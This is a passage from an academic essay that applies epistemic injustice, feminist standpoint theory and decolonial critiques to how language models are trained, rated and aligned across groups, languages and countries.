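where *B* is the bias, *V* is the variance of a single estimate, and *γ* measures how far the estimates share the same random errors. Suppose a model has *B* = 0.3, *V* = 0.04 and *γ* = 0.9, while human annotators have *B* = 0.1, *V* = 1 and *γ* = 0.05. With ten estimates each, the model does better, with an error of 0.126 against the annotators' 0.155. With 100 each, the annotators' error falls to 0.070, and the model's stays at 0.126.

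Adding people helps because their errors partly cancel out, whereas more samples from one model mostly repeat the same mistakes. The paper concludes that models tend to do better for large, varied groups. People do better for cohesive groups that models know little about or stereotype. Many marginalised groups fit this description.

More detailed personas may not solve the problem. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that flattening comes from treating identity as a fixed trait, even though the same person behaves differently in different contexts. A representative set of personas would still have this flaw.

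### Who is responsible

It isn't obvious that a language model can commit an epistemic injustice. Lockwood (2026) says in *Equity Bias* that AI systems do, citing recruitment software that ranks minority candidates below equally qualified others. Such ranking is discrimination, but it needn't involve disbelieving what a candidate says. Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice also requires prejudice, which she understands as a judgment that resists evidence because of some emotional investment. An innocent mistake doesn't count, and a model may have no such investment.

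In the therapy example, though, the parent ends up giving autistic adults too little credibility. The model is like a clerk who summarises testimony for a jury. A slanted summary can lead the jury to discount a witness even if the clerk is not prejudiced against the witness. In the model's case, the prejudice may come from the people who wrote the training text, or from readers who already distrust the group.

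The other concepts transfer more easily to AI. Fricker treats hermeneutical injustice as structural, so no particular person has to commit it. Dotson's account requires only ignorance that is predictable and harmful, and a model can be ignorant in this sense without being prejudiced.

A model can't be held responsible for the harm, so people must be. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between the makers' own positions, the behaviour they intend, and what the system actually does, which people often confuse. They trace all three through each stage of development and use. Intent and outcome differed, for example, in the filtering of C4, a large collection of web text. Developers meant to remove harmful content, but the filter also removed African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

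The phrase "activists claim" could likewise have several sources. It may be common in the news articles a model learned from, or raters may have preferred answers that deferred to experts. A company could have given the model hidden instructions to favour medical authorities, or the parent may have asked what "activists" say. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political test. Users and the companies that deploy models can therefore greatly affect the result, but companies usually keep their instructions secret, so it is hard for outsiders to find the cause.

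Developers bear more responsibility once someone has shown them a pattern, because they can correct it for every user, while a careful reader can correct only their own judgment. Kay and colleagues warn that developers' position of power may make them less likely to notice such patterns, and that they may not correct the patterns even when they see the evidence.

### Whether unbiased output is possible

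Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a language model cannot have an unbiased position, because bias is a deviation from a standard and language models in general use have no such standard. A system that makes decisions about loans, for example, can be judged against a law or a benchmark. Instead of asking "is this biased?" of a language model, they would ask "where is this spoken from?" They call the answer the model's positionality, which the data, the raters, the company and the conversation all help to form.

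They reject the idea that a model speaks from nowhere, and also a recent proposal that it speaks from everywhere because it has absorbed so many people's writing. They call its position "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address", because developers select the training text and particular raters then judge the answers.

This is a good argument against calling a model neutral without saying by what standard, but it doesn't show that all answers are equally slanted or that nobody can measure the slant. Possible standards include whether a model's answer stays the same when only the group holding a view changes, and whether its portrayal of a group matches what members say. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that researchers can measure bias in limited situations. Many of the complaints in this debate concern such situations, so developers can address them without first finding a completely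 neutral viewpoint.

Lockwood also thinks neutral systems are impossible, and proposes including biases from more perspectives and letting people challenge those biases. Adding perspectives would help if a view were missing, but the therapy example already included the autistic adults' view. Letting people challenge the wording would help more, particularly if autistic people could do so.

Murray-Rust and colleagues consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that feminist scholars developed positionality partly to explain why people give marginalised knowers too little credibility, so it may seem wrong to apply the concept to corporate products. They reply that they use it to criticise the excessive credibility people give those products. The second is that a model is not an accountable speaker. They agree, but argue that people treat it as one, so asking what position its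 words express is still useful.

They want the people who build and deploy models to state these positions and take responsibility for them, so that others can contest them. For instance, a chatbot could disclose that its raters were mostly people without disabilities, which might make a parent more cautious about its advice on autism. But if most users skipped the disclosure, their trust would not change, and the proposal has not yet been tested on readers.

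## Standpoint theory and whose judgment to trust

On Fricker's definition, whether a speaker suffers testimonial injustice depends on how much credibility they deserve. Feminist standpoint theorists give a partial answer to how much that is, arguing that people in marginalised groups are often better placed than others to understand the arrangements that disadvantage them. If so, a developer who counts every rater equally may let less accurate judgments outvote more accurate ones, which should worry even someone who has no objection to majority rule.

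Standpoint theory emerged in the 1970s among feminists in the social sciences. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* recounts, Marx and later Georg Lukács had argued that workers could understand capitalism better than capitalists could. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock made a parallel argument about women.

### Three theses

In *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, Milanovich (2025) credits the philosopher Alison Wylie with first presenting standpoint theory as a set of three theses.

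The **situated knowledge thesis** holds that what people know depends partly on their social position. A wheelchair user notices that a building has stairs and no ramp, while someone who can walk just sees an entrance. Hartsock's example was housework and care. Women did most of this work, so they could see how the usual division of labour failed to meet people's needs, which men could ignore.

The **achievement thesis** holds that people have to work out a standpoint together, by reflecting on the power they live under and resisting it, rather than getting one automatically from their social position. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding wrote that a feminist standpoint is not something "anyone can have simply by claiming it". The usual example is the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement, in which women compared experiences and looked for their common causes.

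Milanovich illustrates the difference with Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair at a college in a Manhattan tower. Elsabeth can tell the college which doors lack automatic buttons because she encounters them every day. Milanovich counts this as knowledge from Elsabeth's position, but not yet as a standpoint. To develop a standpoint, Elsabeth would have to examine with others why the college treats such barriers as normal. She might come to see her embarrassment as something society had taught her, or find that trans students also lack a safe toilet.

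The **epistemic advantage thesis** holds that a standpoint gives people a better understanding of some subjects than they could get from a dominant position. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women academics as "outsiders within," who know the university's rules as members and notice assumptions that other members take for granted.

Theorists disagree about whether outsiders can reach a marginalised group's standpoint. Collins wrote that Black women's angle of vision is "unavailable to others", whereas Harding thought that men could achieve a feminist standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, sides with Harding. She argues that the opposing view gives privileged people an excuse for staying ignorant, and that it has historical counterexamples. In 1975 the white feminist Susan Brownmiller published an influential book on rape that repeated a racist myth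 about Black men, which Gerda Lerner, also a white feminist, had criticised in 1972. Brownmiller's social position made her mistake more likely, but not inevitable. Similarly, a development team with no disabled members would be more likely to make mistakes about disability, but could still avoid them.

### Haraway and Harding on objectivity

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argues that people can be objective even if all knowledge comes from some position. She says objectivity is about "particular and specific embodiment", so people become more objective by saying where they see from and answering for what they claim. She rejects the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular, which she calls the "God trick".

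According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, Haraway also rejects relativism, the idea that all views are equally good, because it too lets people avoid responsibility for their descriptions of the world. A chatbot that lists four views on immigration could make either mistake, by presenting the list as complete or by treating a well-supported claim and a baseless one as equally good.

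Harding calls her proposal **strong objectivity**. Scientists normally check whether the evidence supports a hypothesis, but they pay less attention to why they chose that hypothesis. If all researchers share an assumption, none of them may notice it. Harding wants them to examine their assumptions as critically as their data. She recommends starting research from the lives of marginalised people, where different questions come up, such as why so many women work one shift at a job and another at home.

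This is advice about where to begin, and the answers still need evidence. Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson describe a case from archaeology in which researchers who paid attention to gender looked at evidence on netting and basketry. That research widened the range of evidence and led archaeologists to re-examine established hypotheses.

A team testing a filter for abusive posts might measure only its overall accuracy. If the team started from the experiences of people whose posts the filter removes, it would also ask whose harmless posts the filter mistakes for abuse. This matters because such filters have disproportionately labelled posts in African American English as toxic.

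### What the advantage covers

Standpoint theorists claim that members of a subordinated group know more than others about some subjects, much as a mechanic knows more than a driver about what is wrong with a car. They usually limit this claim to contested subjects connected with the group's own subordination. An undocumented immigrant may know very well how employers use the threat of deportation, but that does not make her better than an economist at estimating how immigration affects wages across a country.

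Tilton collects several reasons to expect an advantage within these limits. Marginalised people may have better evidence, since bigots often hide their behaviour from anyone who is not a target. They have more reason to look for evidence, because mistakes harm them more. They may also develop concepts that others lack.

Some people in less powerful groups also have to understand two social worlds, their own and the dominant group's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori, who had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonisers could manage without learning Māori. But understanding both worlds does not always lead to insight. Uma Narayan, whose work on veiling raised the charge of paternalism, points out that people may cope with two worlds by suppressing part of themselves in one of them or by imitating the dominant group.

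Early standpoint theorists made the stronger claim that the standpoint of the oppressed reveals the basic workings of society and represents it in relation to universal human interests. Collins, Harding and Hartsock later moved towards more limited claims about practical advantage. Wylie describes the advantage as contingent, so researchers have to show in each case that a group has it.

### When the best-placed rater is outvoted

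The philosophers Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher apply these ideas to AI in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step in development that suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. Their main example is hate speech labelling, and they use invented numbers to show how the problem arises.

Suppose ten raters judge a post that attacks a minority with a coded phrase. Two of the raters belong to that minority, and one of the two has spent years in a group that documents such attacks.

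1. She recognises the phrase and labels the post hateful. The other nine label it harmless.
2. The developer takes a majority vote, so the final label is "harmless".
3. A filter trained on that label learns to let the phrase through.
4. The developer publishes only the final label, so nobody who uses the data later can see that a rater disagreed.

Members of the minority then complain about the filter. The developer replaces three of the other raters with people from the minority, who now make up half the panel. If none of the three has come across the phrase, the vote is still nine to one. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that this kind of inclusion can leave the developer without the knowledge it needed, and can also lead it to trust the label more because minority raters supported it.

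Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think every minority opinion deserves protection. A lone dissenter may have misread the post, and the vote alone is not enough to tell. They therefore suggest asking raters for their reasons and letting them respond to one another. If the dissenter explains where she has seen the phrase, the others can check. A rater can also lose influence if the others find that her reason is a bad one.

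They also reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only for "subjective" tasks. Suppose one evaluator sees that an AI system's output could reveal someone's identity, because she knows of another dataset that could be combined with it. Her colleagues don't know about that dataset and see no risk. Whether the output could identify someone is a factual question, and averaging the evaluators' judgments would discard the correct one.

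### Experiments with annotators

To test these claims, researchers would need to know whether targeted groups rate offensive content differently, and whether any difference comes from group membership or from what some members have learned. An early study relevant to the second question, Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, so political experience did not simply make people quicker to take offence. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, though this may mean only that the activists labelled more consistently.

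In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to estimate how members of a targeted group would rate a text when few of them are on the panel. They trained a model to predict an individual rater's score from the rater's demographic details and answers to survey questions about online content, then combined this with a prediction of which group the text targeted. The model was 22 per cent better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33 per cent better at predicting how much raters would disagree.

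Later work casts doubt on how much of this can be explained by demographic details. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added demographic information to models of individual raters' toxicity judgments and found no significant improvement. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, reports a similar result for large language models on five tasks. Training improved the models' predictions, but mostly because they learned the habits of particular raters rather than how groups differ. These results don't contradict Fleisig and colleagues, who also used raters' answers about their experiences and opinions, but they suggest that a demographic label is a poor substitute for asking the person.

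Even where groups differ on average, as in Ali and colleagues' experiment on gender-related prompts, members of the same group disagree widely. A developer who hired one woman or one Black rater to speak for their group could therefore get a very different answer by hiring someone else from that group.

These studies show that raters differ, but not which of them is right. They also do not separate group membership from an achieved standpoint. Waseem's activists differed from the crowd workers in political experience, but may have differed in other ways too. A better test would compare raters from the same group, some of whom had taken part in organising against the abuse in question and some of whom had not. It would also need a separate measure of harm, such as whether people who received the messages later left the platform.

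### Essentialism and circularity

Critics object that standpoint theory is essentialist, meaning that it assumes all members of a group, such as women, share a fixed nature or outlook. Feminists of colour found that theories about "the standpoint of women" often described fairly privileged white women. Standpoint theorists replied by recognising many standpoints, including the Black feminist standpoint that Collins described. But Black women also differ from one another, and critics see no natural point at which to stop dividing groups.

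How finely to divide a group probably depends on the question. Wheelchair users differ in class, race and politics, but these differences hardly matter for judging whether a wheelchair fits through a door. They may matter a great deal for judging how a university treats disabled students. The achievement thesis also helps, because it does not assume that everyone in a group sees the same things.

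Another objection is that the theory is circular. If all knowledge comes from some position, as the philosopher Helen Longino argues, there is no neutral position from which to decide which position is better.

The same problem affects any attempt to weight raters by accuracy. Suppose hateful and harmless posts are equally common and raters make independent errors. The most accurate way to combine their votes is then to give each rater a weight of

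ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the rater's chance of being right. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets about 0.41. The better rater would outweigh five of the others if they all disagreed with her, but not six.

On these figures, the nine raters who missed the coded phrase would still outvote the one who recognised it. But they all missed it for the same reason, so their errors are not independent. If they would always make the same mistakes, their nine votes carry no more information than one, and her vote should decide the label. To find out whether they do, the developer first needs someone to supply the correct labels for some posts.

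Kristina Rolin, another philosopher, answers the charge of circularity by arguing that inquiry never starts from nothing. In any context, people take some beliefs for granted until someone gives a reason to doubt them, and they can use those beliefs to judge others. The raters might all accept, for example, that a phrase is hateful if people regularly use it to threaten a minority, and they could then check how people use it. This would settle many cases, though not a dispute about what should count as a threat.

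### Bright and Milanovich on achievement

The achievement thesis avoids essentialism, but it requires someone to decide who has achieved a standpoint. Bright (2024), in *Duboisian Leadership through Standpoint Epistemology*, would drop the thesis. As Milanovich reports, he fears that achieving a standpoint will in practice mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Educated people could then claim to speak for a group without finding out what its members believe.

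Bright takes a group's standpoint to be the view that would win a majority vote among the marginalised people the question affects. He says this develops W. E. B. Du Bois's democratic thought, and defends it with Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies if each member of the group is more likely than not to be right about their own oppression and members do not simply copy one another.

Milanovich replies that this would commit Bright to almost anything that most of a group believes, including prejudice against another marginalised group and beliefs that oppression itself has produced. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan gives the example of a woman in rural India who has learned from the people around her that a husband's violence is normal. In such cases each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and by Condorcet's theorem the majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each of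 101 people has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

Milanovich answers the charge of elitism by arguing that a standpoint stays open to revision, so achieving one does not mean accepting a fixed doctrine. An analysis that doesn't fit group members' experience fails as a standpoint. This makes the thesis less dogmatic, but someone still has to judge whether the analysis fits. Milanovich concedes that the theory alone cannot prevent exclusion.

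Bright's method seems better for some questions about AI than for others. If a developer wants to know whether members of a group find a word insulting, their reactions are a large part of the answer, and a poll measures them directly. A poll is less useful for learning whether a filter's errors keep the group out of public debate, because each member sees only a few of the errors. People who have collected and compared many cases may know more about that than the majority. A developer could ask both and investigate where they disagree.

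### The loss of the materialist basis

Marxist standpoint theorists explained why a particular position gives people knowledge. Workers make the goods capitalism depends on, so they see how production works and who profits from it. Hartsock argued that women's domestic work gave them a similar view of family life. Later theorists often claim only that social structures shape what people know. Milanovich notes that this claim can apply more broadly, but it explains less about how any one group comes to know something.

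This matters for rater pools, which developers usually describe by race, gender and age, categories that leave out what people do all day. Milanovich points out that night workers and people who rely on public transport also have distinctive knowledge, though neither is a standard demographic group. Similarly, people who label data for a living probably know better than anyone which instructions make them hide their real opinions, whatever their race or gender.

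The older theory also had a serious weakness, because neither class nor gender alone can explain every form of oppression. Hartsock later put more emphasis on the variety of people's experience. Developers can still follow her in asking what would give a group better knowledge of a subject. If they cannot name the work or experience responsible, they have little reason to expect the group to know more about it.

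### Who reaches the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory but criticises how people apply them. His essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) begins with a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. The story was about a poor, segregated neighbourhood, and neither of them had lived in one. Táíwò was a professor whose parents had entered the United States under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers. The advantages that put him in a position to receive Helen's offer also made his life unlike those of the people she wanted to write about.

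Táíwò calls this habit deference and argues that it leads to elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members gain control over its agenda and resources. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) summarises his further complaints that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people working towards the same goal. He grants that deference is often better than ignoring marginalised people, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present.

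AI developers face the same problem when they recruit raters. Táíwò contrasts about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. A company that wanted Nigerian opinions could easily end up recruiting from the first group, because its members are easier to reach and already speak English. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organisations to find people with relevant standpoints. This may bring in more knowledge, but leaders and professional advocates are also among the people most likely to be consulted anyway.

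Táíwò recommends building institutions that can find things out and get results, instead of practising deference. His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental department insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that put lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with scientists, handed out testing kits and showed that the report was false. The emergency manager who had overseen the change was Black, like many of the people it harmed, but this shared identity had not protected them.

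### Different experience as different evidence

Flint residents drank the water, so they had evidence that officials lacked or ignored, and laboratory tests confirmed it. Feminist empiricists can explain this without a special theory of standpoints. They make only the weaker claim that people with different experiences often have different evidence. Longino and others add that inquiry works better when people with different assumptions have to answer one another's criticisms.

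The hate-speech panel shows how the approaches differ. A believer in the achievement thesis would take the dissenting rater's years of documenting attacks as a reason to trust her. Bright would want to know what most members of the minority think. On the enlarged panel, four of the five called the post harmless, though five people are far too few to represent a group. A feminist empiricist would ask the dissenting rater for examples of the phrase in use. Anyone could then examine them, so the developer would not have to decide first whether she had achieved a standpoint.

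Catherine Hundleby, a standpoint theorist, argues that the empiricist approach overlooks political activity as a source of new hypotheses. The term "sexual harassment", for instance, came from women organising against it. A developer who collects evidence only under existing categories of harm may miss one that has not yet been named.

However, the two positions have moved so close together that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is increasingly hard to say where they disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory but note that the weaker claim supports a similar argument for valuing disagreement. A critic of majority voting can therefore make most of the case by showing that some raters know relevant things that the others don't, without showing that oppression gives people any special insight.

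Both positions are harder to apply to disputes about values. Immigrants who have been detained can correct false beliefs about what detention does to people, and a pluralistic system that leaves out their evidence gives a worse answer. But a citizen who accepts everything they report may still think that border control justifies detention. Some standpoint theorists argue that better values also produce better theories, and that researchers can have good reasons for excluding sexist ones. To extend that argument to detention, they would have to defend a moral judgment about it, and the detainees' knowledge of the conditions would be only part of that defence.

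## Decolonial critiques of Western and English-language dominance

While standpoint theorists mostly compare groups within one society, decolonial critics compare societies. They argue that European empires left behind a ranking of peoples, languages and kinds of knowledge that still shapes AI. They would object to a pluralistic model even if it treated every group within the United States fairly, because people elsewhere would still get a system built around American questions and American ideas of a good answer.

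### Coloniality and biased data

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the phrase "coloniality of power" for the power relations that outlast colonial rule. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) explain in *Decolonial AI* that he located it in control over four areas: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity. Colonisers ranked people by race and used the ranking to decide who gave orders and who did the worst-paid work. Independence changed the government but often left much of that ranking in place.

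In his work on the coloniality of knowledge, the Argentine literary theorist Walter Mignolo argues that Europeans presented their own ideas as valid everywhere and treated other people's as local tradition. A university that teaches Kant under "ethics" and Confucius under "Asian studies" follows this pattern, even if its staff admire Confucius. Mignolo prefers a "pluriversal" world, in which many ways of knowing coexist and nobody treats one as the standard for the rest.

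A decolonial critique is broader than a complaint about biased data. Suppose a health chatbot gives worse answers in Kiswahili than in English because its developers had little Kiswahili text. More text might make the Kiswahili answers as accurate as the English ones without changing who decides which advice is too dangerous to give, who labels the data and for what pay, or where the profits go. A critic of coloniality would question these arrangements too.

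The wider complaint is also harder to test. Rich countries produce more digital text and own more computing power, so wealth alone might explain much of the pattern. Mohamed and colleagues cite economic research linking present-day inequality to colonial activity, which would make colonial history part of the reason these countries are rich. But to show coloniality in a particular system, a critic still needs evidence that colonial history explains something that income does not.

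### Mohamed, Png and Isaac's three tactics

Two of the three, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, worked at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry. They describe three kinds of harm:

- Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend one group's subordination to another. They mention a New Zealand government project to predict which children needed welfare interventions, which initially targeted Māori.
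- Algorithmic exploitation occurs when companies take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection laws were weaker there than in Britain.
- Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules concentrate power or assets in the hands of a few. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their interests.

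Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics in response. The first is a "critical technical practice", in which engineers examine their own assumptions as part of their technical work instead of leaving this to a later ethics review. The second is "reverse tutelage", in which people at the margins teach developers at the centre. Mohamed and colleagues cite a system for scoring toxic comments, which its developers improved after affected users exposed its flaws. The third is to build political communities strong enough to contest a system or have it withdrawn.

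These tactics go further than polling more people. Reverse tutelage would let Kenyans change the developer's questions, not just answer them. However, Mohamed and colleagues offer no test of whether a project has succeeded, and say that tactics do not lead to a conclusive method.

They also warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest". They quote a prediction that poorer countries will become economically dependent on China or the United States, whichever supplies their AI software. China was itself a target of European imperialism, so a country's colonial history does not determine its position in the AI industry.

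### Varshney's charge of moral absolutism

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), IBM researcher Varshney argues that earlier decolonial work had paid little attention to alignment. He accuses AI companies of moral absolutism, meaning they treat one moral outlook as correct everywhere.

Varshney criticizes AI companies on three grounds. First, companies that keep their models closed decide what is right and wrong, and developers elsewhere cannot retrain those models to fit their own communities. Second, the companies start from Western moral philosophy, which mostly looks for principles that apply to everyone. Third, their training methods require explicit instructions, although many societies teach morality through stories, dance or ritual. Varshney also objects that general words like "honest" and "harmless" hide the choices a company has made, and asks "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?"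 He does not object to honesty or harmlessness as such.

His alternative draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes common duties (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*) from particular duties (*viśeṣa-dharma*). Telling the truth and not harming living things are common duties. Particular duties depend on a person's role, relationships and circumstances, so a doctor may value truth and still lie to spare a patient a shock.

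Varshney wants models open enough for local developers to adjust, with values that come from the communities where people use them. Developers should also be able to express those values in forms other than commands, at a cost a community can afford. To keep the cost down, he suggests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

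Here *W* is a square table of the model's weights, and *B* and *A* are much thinner tables that the community trains. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables have a width of 8, *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers and the correction contains 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Communities could share their corrections in an open library, and a controller would choose which to apply to each request.

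Someone still has to design the controller. Suppose a dying woman's children ask the hospital not to tell her the diagnosis, and she asks the hospital's chatbot what is wrong with her. A correction based on family duty would support the children, and one based on patients' right to know would support her. Whoever programs the controller to apply one correction rather than the other makes a moral decision for the family.

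Particular duties can also support a hierarchy, since they depend partly on a person's station, and in India station has long included caste. Varshney acknowledges objections based on patriarchal Hindu texts and on the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. He adds that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. He replies that people can separate Hinduism from caste and sexism, so rejecting the whole tradition would be a mistake. This is reasonable, but a developer would need a standard for deciding which parts of a tradition to keep.

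### Disenclosure and pluriversal alignment

*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) argues that changing a model's values would not be enough. It takes the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who describes decolonisation as removing the barriers that colonial rule put up in land, bodies and minds. Mollema gives political, ecological and epistemic reasons for applying this idea to AI. The political reason is that AI strengthens companies that profit from extracting data and labour. The ecological reason is that Southern countries bear much of the damage from mining while Northern ones get most of the benefits. The epistemic reason is that AI spreads Western knowledge and values as if they were universal.

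Mollema therefore regards correcting bias as a distraction. One supporting claim, that AI "cannot but" reproduce the hateful content of the past, is too strong, because Ali and colleagues showed in experiments that training can make a model's answers less toxic. The better argument is that a less toxic model could still depend on the same mines and enrich the same companies.

Mbembe also holds that people form their identities through relations with others, so he does not think of difference as separation. This view counts against a steerable system with one setting for "Nigerian" values and another for "French" ones, because such a system would treat each people as self-contained.

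But Mollema's aims can conflict. Training a model in hundreds more languages might serve the epistemic aim while using more electricity and minerals, and the idea of disenclosure provides no way to weigh that benefit against the added resource use.

In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, a short 2026 conference paper, Zhang and Lu also criticise fixed cultural profiles. They point out that a highly paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator may live in the same country but have very different relations to AI. Their "relational pluriversal alignment" would give more influence to people who are more exposed to AI's harms, and encourage solidarity between people in different countries who face the same risks. They have not tested the proposal, and they don't explain how to compare a moderator's exposure to violent material with, say, a welfare claimant's exposure to wrongful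 accusations of fraud.

### Languages missing from the web

The clearest measurements concern language. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the real-world strength of 7,613 languages with their presence online. They measured strength, which they call vitality, by the number of first-language speakers and by how well parents pass the language on to children. For online presence, they combined data from 159 billion web pages, 64 million Wikipedia articles, and collections of datasets, models and language archives. They then sorted the languages into four categories:

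| Category | Real-world strength | Online presence | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongholds** | High | High | 33% |
| **Digital Echoes** | Low | High | 6% |
| **Fading Voices** | Low | Low | 36% |
| **Invisible Giants** | High | Low | 27% |

Most of Africa's languages have less online presence than their strength would predict, while even small European languages often have more. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has little presence on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one.

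Khanna and Li say that the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants each have millions of speakers, but their method does not show this. A language needed only above-median strength to qualify, and Ethnologue, the catalogue they used, lists only about 400 languages with at least a million speakers. The cut-off is also unclear, because the two high-strength categories contain about 60 per cent of the languages, while at most half can be above the median. The broad gap between Africa and Europe is more credible than the exact categories.

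Khanna and Li attribute the gap to colonial hierarchies, and object to the term "low-resource language" because it makes a lack of investment sound like a feature of the language. Javanese is a more complicated case. Indonesian nationalists chose a form of Malay as their common language in 1928, which avoided favouring the Javanese, the largest ethnic group. Most Indonesian presidents have nevertheless been of Javanese descent, so a politically powerful group can have a language that is scarce online. Javanese speakers also write in Indonesian, and a model can learn some of their opinions from that text.

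Khanna and Li also predict a vicious circle, in which poor AI performance discourages people from using their language online, leaving even less text for training. They acknowledge that they have no data over time, and the web pages they studied date from November 2023. They also could not count private messages, where people may use these languages heavily.

### Whose survey answers models match

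A model can be fluent in a language without reflecting its speakers' opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models current in early 2025. The preferences varied considerably more than the answers. This lack of variety in the answers also limits what developers can learn from raters. If an Indian rater chooses between two answers that express much the same values, her choice reveals little about her own.

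In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They compared the probability an Anthropic model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

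They then tried two ways of changing this. Asking the model to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers closer to that country's, but some of the new answers relied on stereotypes. Translating the question into another language did not reliably make the answers most similar to those of its speakers. Language can still affect factual answers, such as the airstrike casualty figures that Kay and colleagues discuss.

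In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that all five expressed values similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the three newest models, naming a country in the prompt brought the responses closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories, but not for the rest.

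These figures describe models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how large the gap is today. They also don't show that alignment training caused the gap. In Sorensen and colleagues' comparison, alignment moved Gemma's answers away from those of US and Japanese respondents by similar amounts, which suggests a loss of variety more than a move towards American opinion.

### When a national average imports a hierarchy

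The remedy of matching a model to each country's average opinion can make the model less representative of people who are marginalised within that country. Suppose researchers ask people whether schools should teach only in the national language. The majority makes up 70 per cent of the population, and 80 per cent of its members say yes. The other 30 per cent belong to a linguistic minority, of whom only 10 per cent say yes. The national figure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59 per cent.

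Suppose also that a model built abroad answers yes 30 per cent of the time, which is 29 points from the national figure and 20 points from the minority's. After the developer tunes it to the country, it answers yes 59 per cent of the time, which matches the national figure but is 49 points from the minority's. The model would pass a test of cultural alignment, although its answers are now further from those of the people whose language is at risk.

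Reporting results for groups within each country would expose the problem if the survey reached enough members of each group and they could answer safely. A dissident who expects the government to read her answers may give the official view instead of her own, and the developer would then treat censored answers as public opinion.

### The right not to be represented

Better coverage also assumes that people want developers to include them. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they believed was diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

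Many Indigenous organisations now defend data sovereignty, the principle that a people should govern data about its members, lands and culture. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include "authority to control", and a community with that authority can refuse to share its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that also builds its own language tools, has declined to give outside companies its Māori-language recordings.

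Overton pluralism conflicts with this principle if developers apply it literally. A model meets the formal definition only if it presents every reasonable answer, so it would not meet the definition if it left out teachings that a community had chosen to withhold. Developers could avoid this by recording withheld teachings separately from missing ones, and by not penalising a model for leaving out the withheld ones.

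However, a model may still answer questions about a community that refuses to share information, by relying on what missionaries, anthropologists and tourists wrote about it. Khanna and Li note that commercial language technology already draws on translations and grammars by colonial-era missionaries. To respect the refusal, a developer might have to train the model to say that the community has not made the information public.

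The case for refusal is strongest for sacred knowledge, recordings and genetic data. It is weaker for political opinions that members have already published, since removing these could hurt a community's position in a land dispute. Who refuses on the community's behalf also matters, because leaders who withhold all discussion of marriage customs may silence women who want to criticise those customs.

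### Cultures as packages

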